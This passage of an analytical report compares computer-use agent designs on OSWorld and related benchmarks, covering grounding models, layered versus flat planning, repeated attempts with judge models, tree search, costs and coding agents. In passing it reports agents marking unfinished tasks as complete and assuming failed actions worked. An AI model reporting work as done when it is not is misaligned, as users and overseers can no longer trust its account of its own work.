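By this stage, better grounding was producing smaller gains in task success. On OSWorld-Verified, Savarese and colleagues tested the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the GTA1 grounding model with o3 and GPT-5 as planners. A judge model chose among several proposed actions at each step. The larger grounding model was 13.5 points more accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro but raised task success by only 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5. Changing the planner from o3 to GPT-5 added about 8 points with either grounding model. On WindowsAgentArena,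 however, the choice of planner made little difference.

### How missed clicks add up

Why would a skill as narrow as clicking affect the whole task so strongly? If a task needs $n$ clicks, each lands with probability $p$, and a single miss ruins the attempt, the chance of success is $p^n$. For 20 clicks:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

On tasks that require 20 correct clicks, an agent that misses 5% of its clicks fails almost two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a fifth for an agent that misses 1%. A 90% success rate would require about 99.5% accuracy per click.

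However, the formula underestimates how often real agents succeed. Jedi's best score on OSWorld-G was 63.8%. By the formula, an agent with that accuracy would complete a six-click task only 7% of the time, yet o3 with Jedi completed 51% of OSWorld tasks, and the median task takes at least six actions. OSWorld-G's targets are probably harder to hit than the average click target, and some OSWorld actions are keystrokes, which need no grounding. But the formula is also wrong to treat a miss as final, because a click on an empty part of the window usually does nothing and the agent can try again.

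Let $r$ be the chance that the agent notices a miss and repairs it. The effective accuracy per click becomes

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p + (1-p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, this is 0.99. An agent that recovers from four in five misses therefore completes the 20-click task 82% of the time instead of 36%, with the same click accuracy.

But recovering from missed clicks uses up steps. If, hypothetically, only 30% of clicks land and every miss is harmless, a task that needs six clicks takes 20 attempts on average, which exceeds a 15-step budget but fits easily within 100. This would produce the pattern in o3's scores, which are very low at 15 steps and much higher at 100.

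Several things limit recovery from a missed click. The agent has to notice the miss before it can correct it. Repeating the click may not help, because a model that misreads a small icon may misread it the same way every time. Some misses also do lasting damage, such as deleting the wrong file. Savarese and colleagues note that many actions in real software can't be undone, so an early error can spoil everything after it.

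### One planner with four grounding models

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these combinations on one benchmark of 416 tasks in 15 applications. More than half of the tasks are adapted from OSWorld, and all are sorted into levels by how much the agent must do for itself. At the first level, the user spells out every step. At the second, the user gives only a goal, and the software behaves predictably. At the third, the agent has to cope with surprises such as pop-ups, and at the fourth it has to organise work across several applications. All the agents worked from screenshots and saw their three most recent rounds of interaction.

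| Agent | Steps given | Goal only | Surprises | Complex workflows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | 32.0% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B, trained for computer use | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-7B | 4.0% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
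| GPT-4o with UGround-7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o with OS-Atlas-7B | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

Two further general models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and InternVL3-8B, scored 2.1% and 1.6% overall.

All four grounding models improved GPT-4o's overall score, but by very different amounts. GUI-Actor added 9.6 points, while the other three added between 1.5 and 2.7. They are about the same size, so the benefit of a split depends heavily on which grounding model the developer picks. (The first column covers only 25 tasks, so Aguvis's apparent harm there amounts to two tasks.)

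The best of these combinations tied with UI-TARS-72B, a single end-to-end model. This is evidence against the view that one model can't handle both planning and grounding. UI-TARS may even have been at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues couldn't get it to use only the actions the benchmark permits.

Grounding explains little of the failure on harder tasks. On tasks with surprises, GPT-4o scored 1.7% alone and 1.8% with each of the four grounding models. On complex workflows it scored zero with or without them. Chen and colleagues found that agents filled in a form before reading the email that contained the details, and wrongly assumed that an earlier action had worked. Assuming that an action worked lowers the chance of recovery, $r$, so even an agent that usually clicks in the right place loses tasks to the occasional miss.

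### A missing skill or a limit of the design

The o3 comparison shows that poor grounding can more than halve an agent's score, but it doesn't show that a single model has to ground poorly. XLANG Lab points out that o3 had no specific training for computer use. Jedi supplied the missing grounding skill, but OpenAI could have trained o3 to point at screen elements itself.

Savarese and colleagues list OpenAI's computer-use version of o3 at 42.9% on the original OSWorld, with 200 steps. Ordinary o3 with the 7-billion-parameter GTA1 scored 43.4% with 100 steps, and 45.2% when a judge model chose among several proposed actions. They describe the last result as significantly better than OpenAI's agent, which seems too strong for a 2.3-point difference. Without the judge model, the difference is only half a point, so training o3 for computer use and adding a separate grounding model to ordinary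 o3 produced about the same score.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's agent had twice as many steps and its training presumably taught it more than where to click. But if splitting planning and grounding between two models had a large built-in advantage, it should have appeared in these results.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small end-to-end model, scored 64.2% on OSWorld-G with the rewritten instructions in Savarese and colleagues' tests, about the same as Jedi's 63.8%. Yet it completed only 27.4% of OSWorld-Verified, not much more than o3 alone. o3 with Jedi, which combines o3's reasoning with Jedi's grounding, completed 51.0%. The small model's main weakness was therefore more likely planning than grounding.

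Grounding models overlap with end-to-end models. Savarese and colleagues started GTA1's training from UI-TARS and OpenCUA, existing end-to-end models that already had most of the grounding ability they needed. OpenCUA-32B scored 70.2% on OSWorld-G with rewritten instructions, and GTA1-32B scored 72.2%.

By mid-2025, several models that could run without a separate grounding model were competitive at pointing. The table combines results on OSWorld-G's original instructions from Savarese and colleagues and from Xie, Deng and colleagues.

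| Model | Kind | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | About 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 27.7% | – |
| Operator | Trained for computer use | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| Jedi-7B | Grounding | 39.5% | 54.1% |
| GTA1-7B | Grounding | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| Seed-1.5-VL | General | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Trained for computer use | 61.6% | – |
| GTA1-32B | Grounding | 63.6% | 65.2% |

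Seed-1.5-VL, a general model from ByteDance, scored within three points of the best grounding model on both tests. Even in 2025, therefore, weak grounding was a problem for GPT-4o and o3 but not for general models as a class. No model in the table was close to the 99% accuracy that long tasks would require if the agent couldn't recover from mistakes. ScreenSpot-Pro probably understates everyday accuracy, though, and Xie, Deng and colleagues criticise it for using extreme resolutions that people rarely encounter.

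The evidence for 2026 is less direct and comes mainly from task scores. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified with no separate grounding model and no coding actions. If every task took six actions and any unrepaired error caused the task to fail, that score would require about 97.5% accuracy per action, counting repaired errors as correct. This is only a rough guide, because some tasks can be done through a terminal window with little pointing. Even so, the score would be very hard to reach with o3's level of grounding.

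Instructions for developers have also changed. Sample code in a 2026 OpenAI guide connects the general model GPT-6 Astra to a desktop. The model supplies its own screenshot coordinates, checks the screen after each short group of actions, and recovers from errors itself. If a framework beats such a model today, more accurate clicking probably explains little of its lead, at least on the ordinary office and web software that OSWorld covers.

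## The Agent S systems: layered planning and repeated attempts

Better clicking explains much of the frameworks' early lead, but probably little of their lead over newer models. Frameworks may also do better because they plan better, using separate model calls to set the strategy and carry it out, or because they spend more computation on each task. The Agent S series, from the company Simular, is a useful test of both explanations. Its developers built a layered planner in April 2025, removed it in the version they published that October, and then began running each task up to ten times.

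### How Agent S2 divides a task

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two layers of planning. A "manager" reads the instruction, looks at the screen and writes an ordered list of subgoals. A "worker", the same general model in a different role, works on the first subgoal one action at a time until it reports success or failure.

Suppose the user wants the new rent copied from a landlord's email into the March row of a budget. The manager might list four subgoals: open the email, find the new rent, enter it for March, and save the file. The worker starts by opening the email, and its input indicates that the other subgoals come later.

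For each action that needs a location, the worker chooses one of three "grounding experts". The visual expert is UI-TARS-72B-DPO, an end-to-end model used here only to turn a description into coordinates. The textual expert, a text-recognition program, takes the first and last words of a passage and returns the positions where the passage starts and ends, so that text can be selected precisely. The structural expert takes a list of cells and values and writes them straight into the spreadsheet through LibreOffice's programming interface. This involves no pointing, so "grounding" is a loose term for it. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard nevertheless lists Agent S2 as having no coding actions.

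When the worker finishes a subgoal, the manager checks the new screen and rewrites the rest of the list. Agashe and colleagues call this proactive planning, in contrast to reactive planning, which changes the list only after a failure. In the rent example, the email might give April as the start of the increase. A proactive manager can correct the third subgoal before the worker starts on the spreadsheet, whereas a reactive one would leave it unchanged because opening and reading the email both succeeded.

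### What Agent S2 gained, and from which part

These are the success rates that Agashe and colleagues report on the original OSWorld tasks:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 33.7% |
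| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

The framework added between 8.5 and 11.7 points to each Claude model, and the older Claude with the framework beat the newer one without it. The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 32.7% at 50 steps, uses Claude 3.7 as the baseline, although OpenAI's agent was the strongest end-to-end system in the table. The framework led that agent by only 1.9 points, or about 6% in relative terms.

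The scores also don't isolate the manager's effect, because Agent S2 pairs Claude with UI-TARS for grounding, and adding a grounding model alone had raised o3's score by at least 28 points. On AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, Agashe and colleagues ran Agent S2 without a manager because the tasks are short. It scored 54.3%, against 46.6% for the best UI-TARS model, so layered planning can't have caused that lead.

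Agashe and colleagues tested some parts separately on 65 OSWorld tasks. Proactive planning beat reactive planning by 4.6 points at 15 steps and 6.2 at 50. The mixture of grounding experts raised the score from 27.7% to 30.8% at 15 steps and from 33.9% to 38.5% at 50. But each task in this subset is worth about 1.5 points, so these are gains of two to four tasks. If results varied between runs as much as they later did for Agent S3, the difference between two runs on 65 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and none of the four gains could be clearly distinguished from chance variation.

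A bigger problem for the layered-planning explanation is that both versions in the planning test had a manager. The comparison tests when a manager should revise its list, not whether an agent needs a manager.

In their error analysis, Agashe and colleagues found that planning failures were the most common kind, ahead of grounding failures, which earlier studies had mostly blamed. They define a planning failure as an inadequate plan from the manager, often because it had inaccurate information or misread the task. Planning failures may have been the most common because planning is the hardest part of using a computer, or because the manager was a weak component.

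### The argument against a single model

Agashe and colleagues give three reasons for dividing the work. Fine-tuning a model for one purpose often weakens its other abilities. Collecting enough data to teach one model both reasoning and grounding is slow and expensive. And planning, acting and grounding may each suit a different model.

Agent S2's results partly support this argument. At 50 steps, Claude 3.7 scored 26.0% and UI-TARS 24.6%, while Agent S2, which combined them, scored 34.5%. This shows that two imperfect models with different strengths could do better together than either did alone, but it is evidence only about the models of early 2025. The argument about fine-tuning makes the stronger prediction that one model would struggle to learn both skills, which Agent S2 didn't test.

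The three reasons support using separate models for planning and grounding, but they don't justify adding a manager either. Agent S2's manager and worker ran on the same model, so splitting them added no new abilities and only changed what the model had to reason about in each call.

### Removing the manager

The next major version, Agent S3, has no manager. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, replaced the two layers with a "flat" design in which one model chooses each action and can change its plan at any step. They also added a coding agent. With GPT-5 and 100 steps, the changes had these effects on OSWorld:

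| Version | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 (no manager, with coding agent) | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Removing the manager accounted for 9.1 of the 13.8 points and halved the time. Adding the coding agent accounted for the other 4.7. The split might have been different if the team had added the coding agent first, since a manager could be more or less useful to an agent that can write scripts. Still, 9.1 points is well beyond ordinary run-to-run noise.

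Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that current models can keep track of a short plan while they act, and that a separate list of subgoals can become outdated. This is plausible because Agent S2's manager could revise its list only when the worker finished or gave up on a subgoal. If a pop-up made the subgoal pointless halfway through, the worker would keep pursuing it. A flat agent sees the whole instruction at every step and can change its plan immediately.

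The coding agent works in its own loop. The main model can hand it all or part of a task, and it then writes Python or shell commands for up to 20 rounds, reading the output and any errors after each. When it stops, the main model receives a summary and a checklist, such as which file to open and what it should contain, and checks the result on screen. (How much code helps agents in general is a separate question.)

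This counts against the idea that frameworks led because their planning was layered. With GPT-5, the extra layer made Agent S2 worse and slower. Agent S2 with GPT-5 scored 48.8%, slightly below the 51.0% for o3 with only the Jedi grounding model, despite having a newer planner. By October 2025, the framework at the top of the leaderboard had dropped the hierarchy.

Neither Agent S paper reports a flat version with Claude 3.7 on OSWorld, so a manager may have helped the weaker models available at the time. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) offers some evidence against this from small open models that can run on a single GPU. Qwen3-VL models did consistently worse and used many more tokens when they planned for a separate grounding model, GTA1-7B, than when they acted alone.

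One reason was that the small planners often broke the required format, for example by leaving out a field or writing an action outside its code block, so the grounding model had nothing to execute. Lee and Choi tested a planner-grounder split rather than a manager with subgoals, but a manager's output must also follow a usable format, and a weak model is likely to have trouble with that too.

Planning still matters, since replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner had raised scores by about 20 points. The flat agent also plans, but in the same call that chooses the action, as an end-to-end agent does.

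### Ten attempts and a judge

Agent S3 also runs a whole task several times and submits the best attempt. This is only useful if the system can identify the best one, which is difficult because a single attempt may contain dozens of nearly identical screenshots.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turn each rollout into a "behavior narrative". For every step, a model receives the action and screenshots from before and after it. The second screenshot comes three seconds after the action, to give slow pages time to load. For mouse actions, the first screenshot has a marker at the pointer's position, and the model also gets an enlarged crop of that area from the second. The model then writes down what actually changed, which catches missed clicks that the agent assumed had worked.

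A judge model then reads all the narratives together, along with the first and last screenshots from each attempt, and picks one attempt as if answering a multiple-choice question. It is instructed to cite specific facts and contrast the attempts.

Ten attempts raised the OSWorld score from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% with GPT-5 Mini. Three attempts added 6.4 points on WindowsAgentArena and 3.5 on AndroidWorld. These gains on other benchmarks matter because some of the judge's instructions seem written for OSWorld. One is to prefer an attempt that declares the task impossible if no other attempt succeeded.

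The best-known result, 72.6%, is harder to interpret. Agent S3 with one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0%, but the 72.6% entry combines five attempts by Opus 4.5 with five by GPT-5. Results with four attempts help to separate the effects:

| Attempts | Score after selection | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| 4 by Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 by GPT-5 and 2 by Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
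| 1 each by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

Of the 6.6-point gain from 66.0% to 72.6%, about 3.9 points came from trying four times with Opus 4.5, 1.7 from replacing two of those attempts with GPT-5's, and only 1.0 from the last six attempts. This breakdown is rough because the differences are small and the scores are noisy. Mixing models seems to help because they fail on different tasks. But although the mix of four models in the table's bottom row had at least one successful attempt on the most tasks, the judge's final choices were worse than with Opus 4.5 alone.

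### Where the gain comes from

Repeated attempts can only help on tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Let $D$ be the share of such tasks, $q$ the average success rate of a single attempt on them, and $j$ the share on which the judge picks a successful attempt. Then

$$\text{gain} = D\,(j - q)$$

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that on 159 of 361 tasks, some of ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded and others failed, so $D$ is 0.44. The judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks. The overall scores imply that a randomly chosen attempt would have succeeded on about 62%. The judge's gain over random choice is therefore $0.44 \times (0.784 - 0.62)$, or about 7 points, as observed. A perfect judge would have gained about 17 points, so this one achieved slightly more than two-fifths of the possible gain.

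The judge's accuracy may be higher than those numbers. The team reviewed the 35 tasks on which the benchmark's script marked the judge's choice wrong and decided that the judge was right on most of them, which raised its accuracy to 92.8%. But they didn't recheck the choices that the script marked correct. Any that were marked correct by mistake still count in the judge's favor, so 92.8% is probably somewhat too high.

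Of the twelve real mistakes that remained, eight involved an incorrect narrative. In one of these, the model missed a minus sign and reported that a photo's color setting had gone up when it had gone down. The other four mistakes involved the coding agent. When a script did everything in one step, the rollout's narrative was very short, and the judge preferred longer narratives with many convincing clicks, even when those clicks had undone the script's work.

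Extra attempts add little without a good judge. The team adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, to score each attempt separately from 1 to 5 and pick the highest. With ten GPT-5 Mini attempts, this method reached 50.4%, only slightly above the 49.8% for a single attempt. Comparing the attempts directly reached 60.2%, which fell to 56.0% when the judge was given plain screenshots instead of narratives.

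General LLM agents also have trouble choosing among repeated attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that every selection method had a success rate below the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt. Even GPT-5, used as an outside judge, fell short of that share and sometimes rejected a correct attempt when it was the only one available.

### Choosing at every step

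An agent can also use extra computation within a single attempt. At each step, GTA1 proposes several actions and a judge picks which one to run. With o3 and eight proposals per step, Savarese and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 41.3% to 43.4% at 50 steps, with a similar gain at 100 steps. These gains of about 2 points could be noise, although they appeared at both step limits.

The effect is probably small partly because the judge has to guess what each action will lead to. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add that choosing one step at a time keeps the agent on its current route. If the agent has started to change a setting through a long series of menus, the judge can pick the best next menu but can't discover that another program would have done the job in two clicks.

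Tree search tries to combine the two approaches. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, describe an agent that can return to an earlier state of the computer and try something else. From a promising state it tries up to five different actions, and a judge compares the results with each other and gives each a score from −1 to 1. The agent then chooses where to explore next, and repeats this up to 20 times. From a given state, it picks the action with the highest value of

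$$Q_{\max}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{N}{N(a)+1}}$$

where $Q_{\max}(a)$ is the best score found anywhere beyond action $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that action, $N$ is the total for all actions from that state, and $c$ sets how much to favor rarely tried ones.

Using the best score instead of the average was essential. Suppose three continuations of an action score 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. Their average is zero, so an ordinary search, which uses the average, would tend to pass over the action even though the first continuation may have nearly finished the task. With GPT-5 Mini, switching to the average cut the success rate from 64.3% to 45.4%, which is worse than the 49.8% that Agent S3 scored with the same model in a single attempt without search.

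Tang and colleagues report that their search-based system, Agent Alpha, scored 77.3% on OSWorld with GPT-5.2. This is well above Agent S3's best score, but Agent Alpha used a newer model. Their comparison of both systems on GPT-5 Mini is more informative. Agent Alpha scored 64.3%, while Agent S3 scored 54.3% with three attempts of up to 30 steps each. The abstract describes the computation as equivalent, which is only partly fair. The two systems may have taken a similar number of actions, since the limit was about 100 for Agent Alpha's search and 90 for Agent S3's three attempts combined. But on tasks they solved, Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds and Agent S3 took 313.

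Both methods need copies of the computer or a way to restore its earlier state, which limits their practical use. Virtual machines make this easy, but they can't undo actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts can interfere with each other when they share online accounts, such as email and shopping carts.

Simulation may get around this. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts the outcome of each action, and the agent carries out only the plan with the best predicted result. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps through code, GPT-5.4 improved from 52.3% with one simulated attempt to 65.3% with sixteen. Predicting what a full desktop will look like after a click is probably harder.

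### The price in time and money

Frameworks are slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 and GTA1 with o3 on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took nearly twice as long. The paper also mentions an agent that needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds.

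Nearly all of this time went on calls to large models. Planning took 53% of Agent S2's time, and reflection, in which a model checks whether the last action worked, took another 34%. For GTA1, planning took 75% and judging 23%. Grounding took less than 4% in both. Steps also became slower as a task went on, because each prompt included the history of all earlier steps.

However, grounding errors caused indirect harm by wasting steps, time and money. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the planner chose the right action but the grounding model kept clicking in the wrong place. On a task to make Bing the default search engine, such loops wasted 72 of 100 steps, and the worst loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes. A planner that relies on a separate model to locate click targets can do little about this except reword its description of the target.

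Abhyankar and colleagues report that GTA1 costs an average of $2.43 per task. But the token totals they list for the same 39 tasks come to about $307, or nearly $8 per task, so the actual cost may be higher. Agent S3 with GPT-5 costs less per attempt, at $0.72. Running ten attempts instead of one raises its success rate by 7.3 points and adds about $6.60 per task, which works out to roughly $90 for each additional task solved.

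To measure wasted steps, Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the shortest reasonable way to do every OSWorld task. They then scored 16 agents with a formula that gives less credit for a success the more steps it took:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{f}}{S}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the agent passed task $t$ and 0 if it failed, $h_t$ is the number of steps a person needs, $a_t$ is the number the agent took, $\bar{f}$ is the average length of a failed attempt, and $S$ is the step budget. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 41.4% but an efficiency score of 15.6%. The score fell to 9.6% when actions that a person could do from the same screenshot, such as clicking a box, typing and pressing Enter, counted as one step.

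The paper concludes from these ratios that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. This overstates the waste on successful tasks, because the second bracket also penalizes long failures. An agent that wasted no steps on the tasks it passed but used half its step budget on the ones it failed would appear to take twice as many steps as needed.

End-to-end agents used their steps no more efficiently than the frameworks did. UI-TARS-1.5, a single model, fell from 40.3% to 14.4%, almost the same ratio as Agent S2. But an end-to-end agent makes only one model call per step, while GTA1 makes at least four planning calls, a judging call and often a grounding call. Abhyankar and colleagues argue that one call to a large enough model could take as long as several calls to smaller ones, but they timed only the two frameworks.

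### Would an end-to-end agent gain as much?

Repeated attempts improve an agent's score if it completes some tasks on some attempts but not others, and if the judge choosing between attempts does better than chance. The formula for the gain doesn't depend on how the agent works, so an equally inconsistent end-to-end agent should gain about as much from ten attempts as Agent S3 did.

By a rough calculation from leaderboard scores, the frameworks' 7-point lead at the end of October 2025 depended almost entirely on Agent S3's ten attempts per task. Repeated attempts raised Agent S3's score by 7.3 points. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gained as much, its score would have risen from 62.9% to 70.2%, eliminating the lead.

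That is a projection, and none of these papers reports running an end-to-end agent ten times on OSWorld and picking the best attempt. In the closest test, Savarese and colleagues applied GTA1's step-by-step selection to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with up to 32 proposals at each step. The model improved at all three step budgets, and it did better with 32 proposals and only 15 steps than with one proposal and 100 steps. So an end-to-end model can benefit from extra computation, at least when it starts from a low score.

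A gain like this can depend on which model does the judging. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 ten times with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, and it averaged 33.3%. When the same model also wrote the narratives and judged them, the score rose to 40.9%. When GPT-5 did both jobs, it rose to 51.5%. More than half of the gain with GPT-5 came from using a stronger model rather than from giving the original agent more tries.

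Extra computation sometimes helps very little. Lee and Choi found that raising the step budget from 15 to 100 barely improved small end-to-end agents. The agents ran out of steps less often but more often marked unfinished tasks as complete. For their split agents, increasing the number of candidate plans from one to four recovered only part of the performance lost by splitting.

The lead in late 2025 also depends partly on definition, because an end-to-end model with a selector counts as a framework. To that extent, the lead came from spending more, and any developer willing to pay could have had the same benefit.

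However, repeated rollouts can't explain the frameworks' lead in 2026. In Yutori's copy of the results, the frameworks that have held first place since February all made one attempt per task. They may still use more computation than a bare model within each attempt, which the column for repeated rollouts doesn't show. GTA1 is also marked "no" in that column, even though it considers several proposals at every step.

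## CoAct-1: agents that write code as well as click

Every framework that has held first place on OSWorld-Verified since August 2025 could run code, while nearly all the end-to-end agents ranked below them could only click and type. That difference alone might explain the frameworks' lead. CoAct-1, the first of those frameworks, provides a fairly good test of this because its developers also ran it without its programming part.

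### How CoAct-1 divides a task

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) describes a system of three agents. An orchestrator reads the request, looks at the screen and assigns one subtask at a time, but can't operate the computer. A programmer writes Python or Bash, the usual command language on Linux, and revises its script after reading the output, for up to 20 rounds. An interface operator clicks and types for up to 25 steps per subtask. In the best version, the orchestrator is o3, the programmer is the smaller o4-mini, and the operator is the model behind OpenAI's computer-use agent.

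When a subtask ends, the orchestrator receives a summary of the work, plus a screenshot if the operator handled the subtask. CoAct-1 then clears the worker's record so that old details don't interfere with the next subtask. The orchestrator's instructions are to try the programmer first for any change to a file, then have the operator reopen the file so that the script's changes show up.

These handovers can hide errors. In one example from the paper, the operator mistypes a value near the top of a spreadsheet and then scrolls down. The orchestrator gets only the final screenshot, where the wrong cell no longer appears, so it can't catch the mistake.

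### Renaming a hundred photos

Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), the announcement of a model that can both click and write code, gives an example of the actions a script can save. Suppose a user wants to rename 100 photos from names like IMG_1337.jpg to paris-trip-001.jpg, paris-trip-002.jpg and so on. An agent renaming them one by one needs four actions for each file: right-click, choose "Rename", type the new name and press Enter. That makes 400 actions, so a 100-step budget runs out after 25 files. Even with no step limit and 99.9% reliability per action, the agent would complete all 400 without an error only about two-thirds of the time.

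An agent that can run code needs one action:

```bash
n=1
for f in IMG_*.jpg; do
  mv "$f" "$(printf 'paris-trip-%03d.jpg' "$n")"
  n=$((n+1))
done
```

A second action can list the folder to check the result. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of scripting, because Ubuntu's file manager can rename all the selected files from a template. An agent that knew this would need fewer than ten actions. Scripts also carry a risk, since a mistake in the loop affects all 100 files at once.

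Most OSWorld tasks are much shorter than this, so the average saving is smaller. On the tasks it passed, CoAct-1 took an average of 10.15 steps, compared with 15.22 for GTA1 and 14.90 for UI-TARS. OpenAI's agent took 6.14, but it passed about half as many tasks as CoAct-1, and those were probably the shorter ones.

### What the code added

The table compares CoAct-1 with two frameworks that also used o3 for planning but, according to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, had no coding actions.

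| Step budget | CoAct-1 | Agent S2.5 with o3 | o3 with Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39.8% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 56.4% | 54.2% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 59.9% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| 150 | 60.8% | – | – |

With 15 steps, CoAct-1 had no advantage. With 100, it led Agent S2.5 by 3.9 points, which is slightly less than two equally good agents could differ by chance. The results without one of the two workers are more informative:

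| Tasks | Code only | Interface only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| VS Code and GIMP | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Adding the programmer raised the overall score by 10.1 points. The gain was largest on office tasks (21 points) and tasks with several applications (12 points). It was small in VS Code and GIMP, and on operating-system tasks the version with code solved one fewer task. In office programs, code alone and clicking alone each solved a little over 40% of tasks, but together they solved 65%, so they must have succeeded on substantially different tasks.

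The interface-only version seems to have kept the orchestrator, because OpenAI's interface model alone scores 31.4% in the same paper. If so, adding o3 as a planner raised the score by about 19 points, nearly twice as much as adding code did. With o4-mini as both orchestrator and programmer, the full system scored 43.4%, less than the version with o3 and no code.

Writing code also doesn't help an agent that misunderstands the software. In one task, the user wanted VS Code to keep the cursor in the debug console while debugging. The programmer agent searched the settings for "debug" and "console" and missed the right one, whose name refers to the editor and to breaks in a debugging session.

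In August 2025, CoAct-1 was 16.9 points ahead of the best end-to-end agent, Claude Sonnet 4. Without its programmer agent, it would have been 6.8 points ahead, so code accounted for more than half of its lead. But if the leaderboard had banned code, Agent S2.5 would have been the top framework, 12.1 points ahead of Claude, so code added less than 5 points to the lead of frameworks as a group.

### How much of OSWorld a script can do

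Epoch AI's audit found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal and another 30% are largely scriptable, which gives a rough idea of how often an agent could use code on the benchmark. One terminal task is to force a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer to quit. Another is to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes one command or several clicks.

One of the largely scriptable tasks is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which file is open, but a short Python script can do the rest.

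Some of the roughly 10% of tasks with serious errors penalise correct work. In one, the agent has to calculate a median price from a table. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other checks are too lenient. When the user asks to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet, the check accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%.

About 45% of the benchmark's tasks are terminal-only or largely scriptable, and these seem the most feasible for agents that can't see the screen. CoAct-1's programmer, working without the operator, scored below that share, at 35.7%, but newer coding agents have exceeded it. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes a test from May in which researchers installed two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines. Each agent received the ordinary task instruction and no added component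 for controlling the interface.

| Model | Working by screen | Command-line agent | Command-line agent, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

By the benchmark's own checks, the command-line agents scored 25 and 28 points lower than the same models using the screen. They still solved half the tasks in a benchmark meant for graphical interfaces. The impossible tasks, about 8% of the total, may partly explain why they scored above 45%, since an agent can sometimes recognise these without looking at the screen.

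The audited scores are harder to interpret. The audit raised the command-line results by more than 17 points, but the researchers list no audited scores for the screen agents, which might also have gained. If the audit mainly credited correct work that the checks had rejected, OSWorld scores may be too low for agents that write code, including the frameworks at the top of the leaderboard. Until someone audits both kinds of agent in the same way, the unaudited difference is safer to use.

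### Ready-made commands

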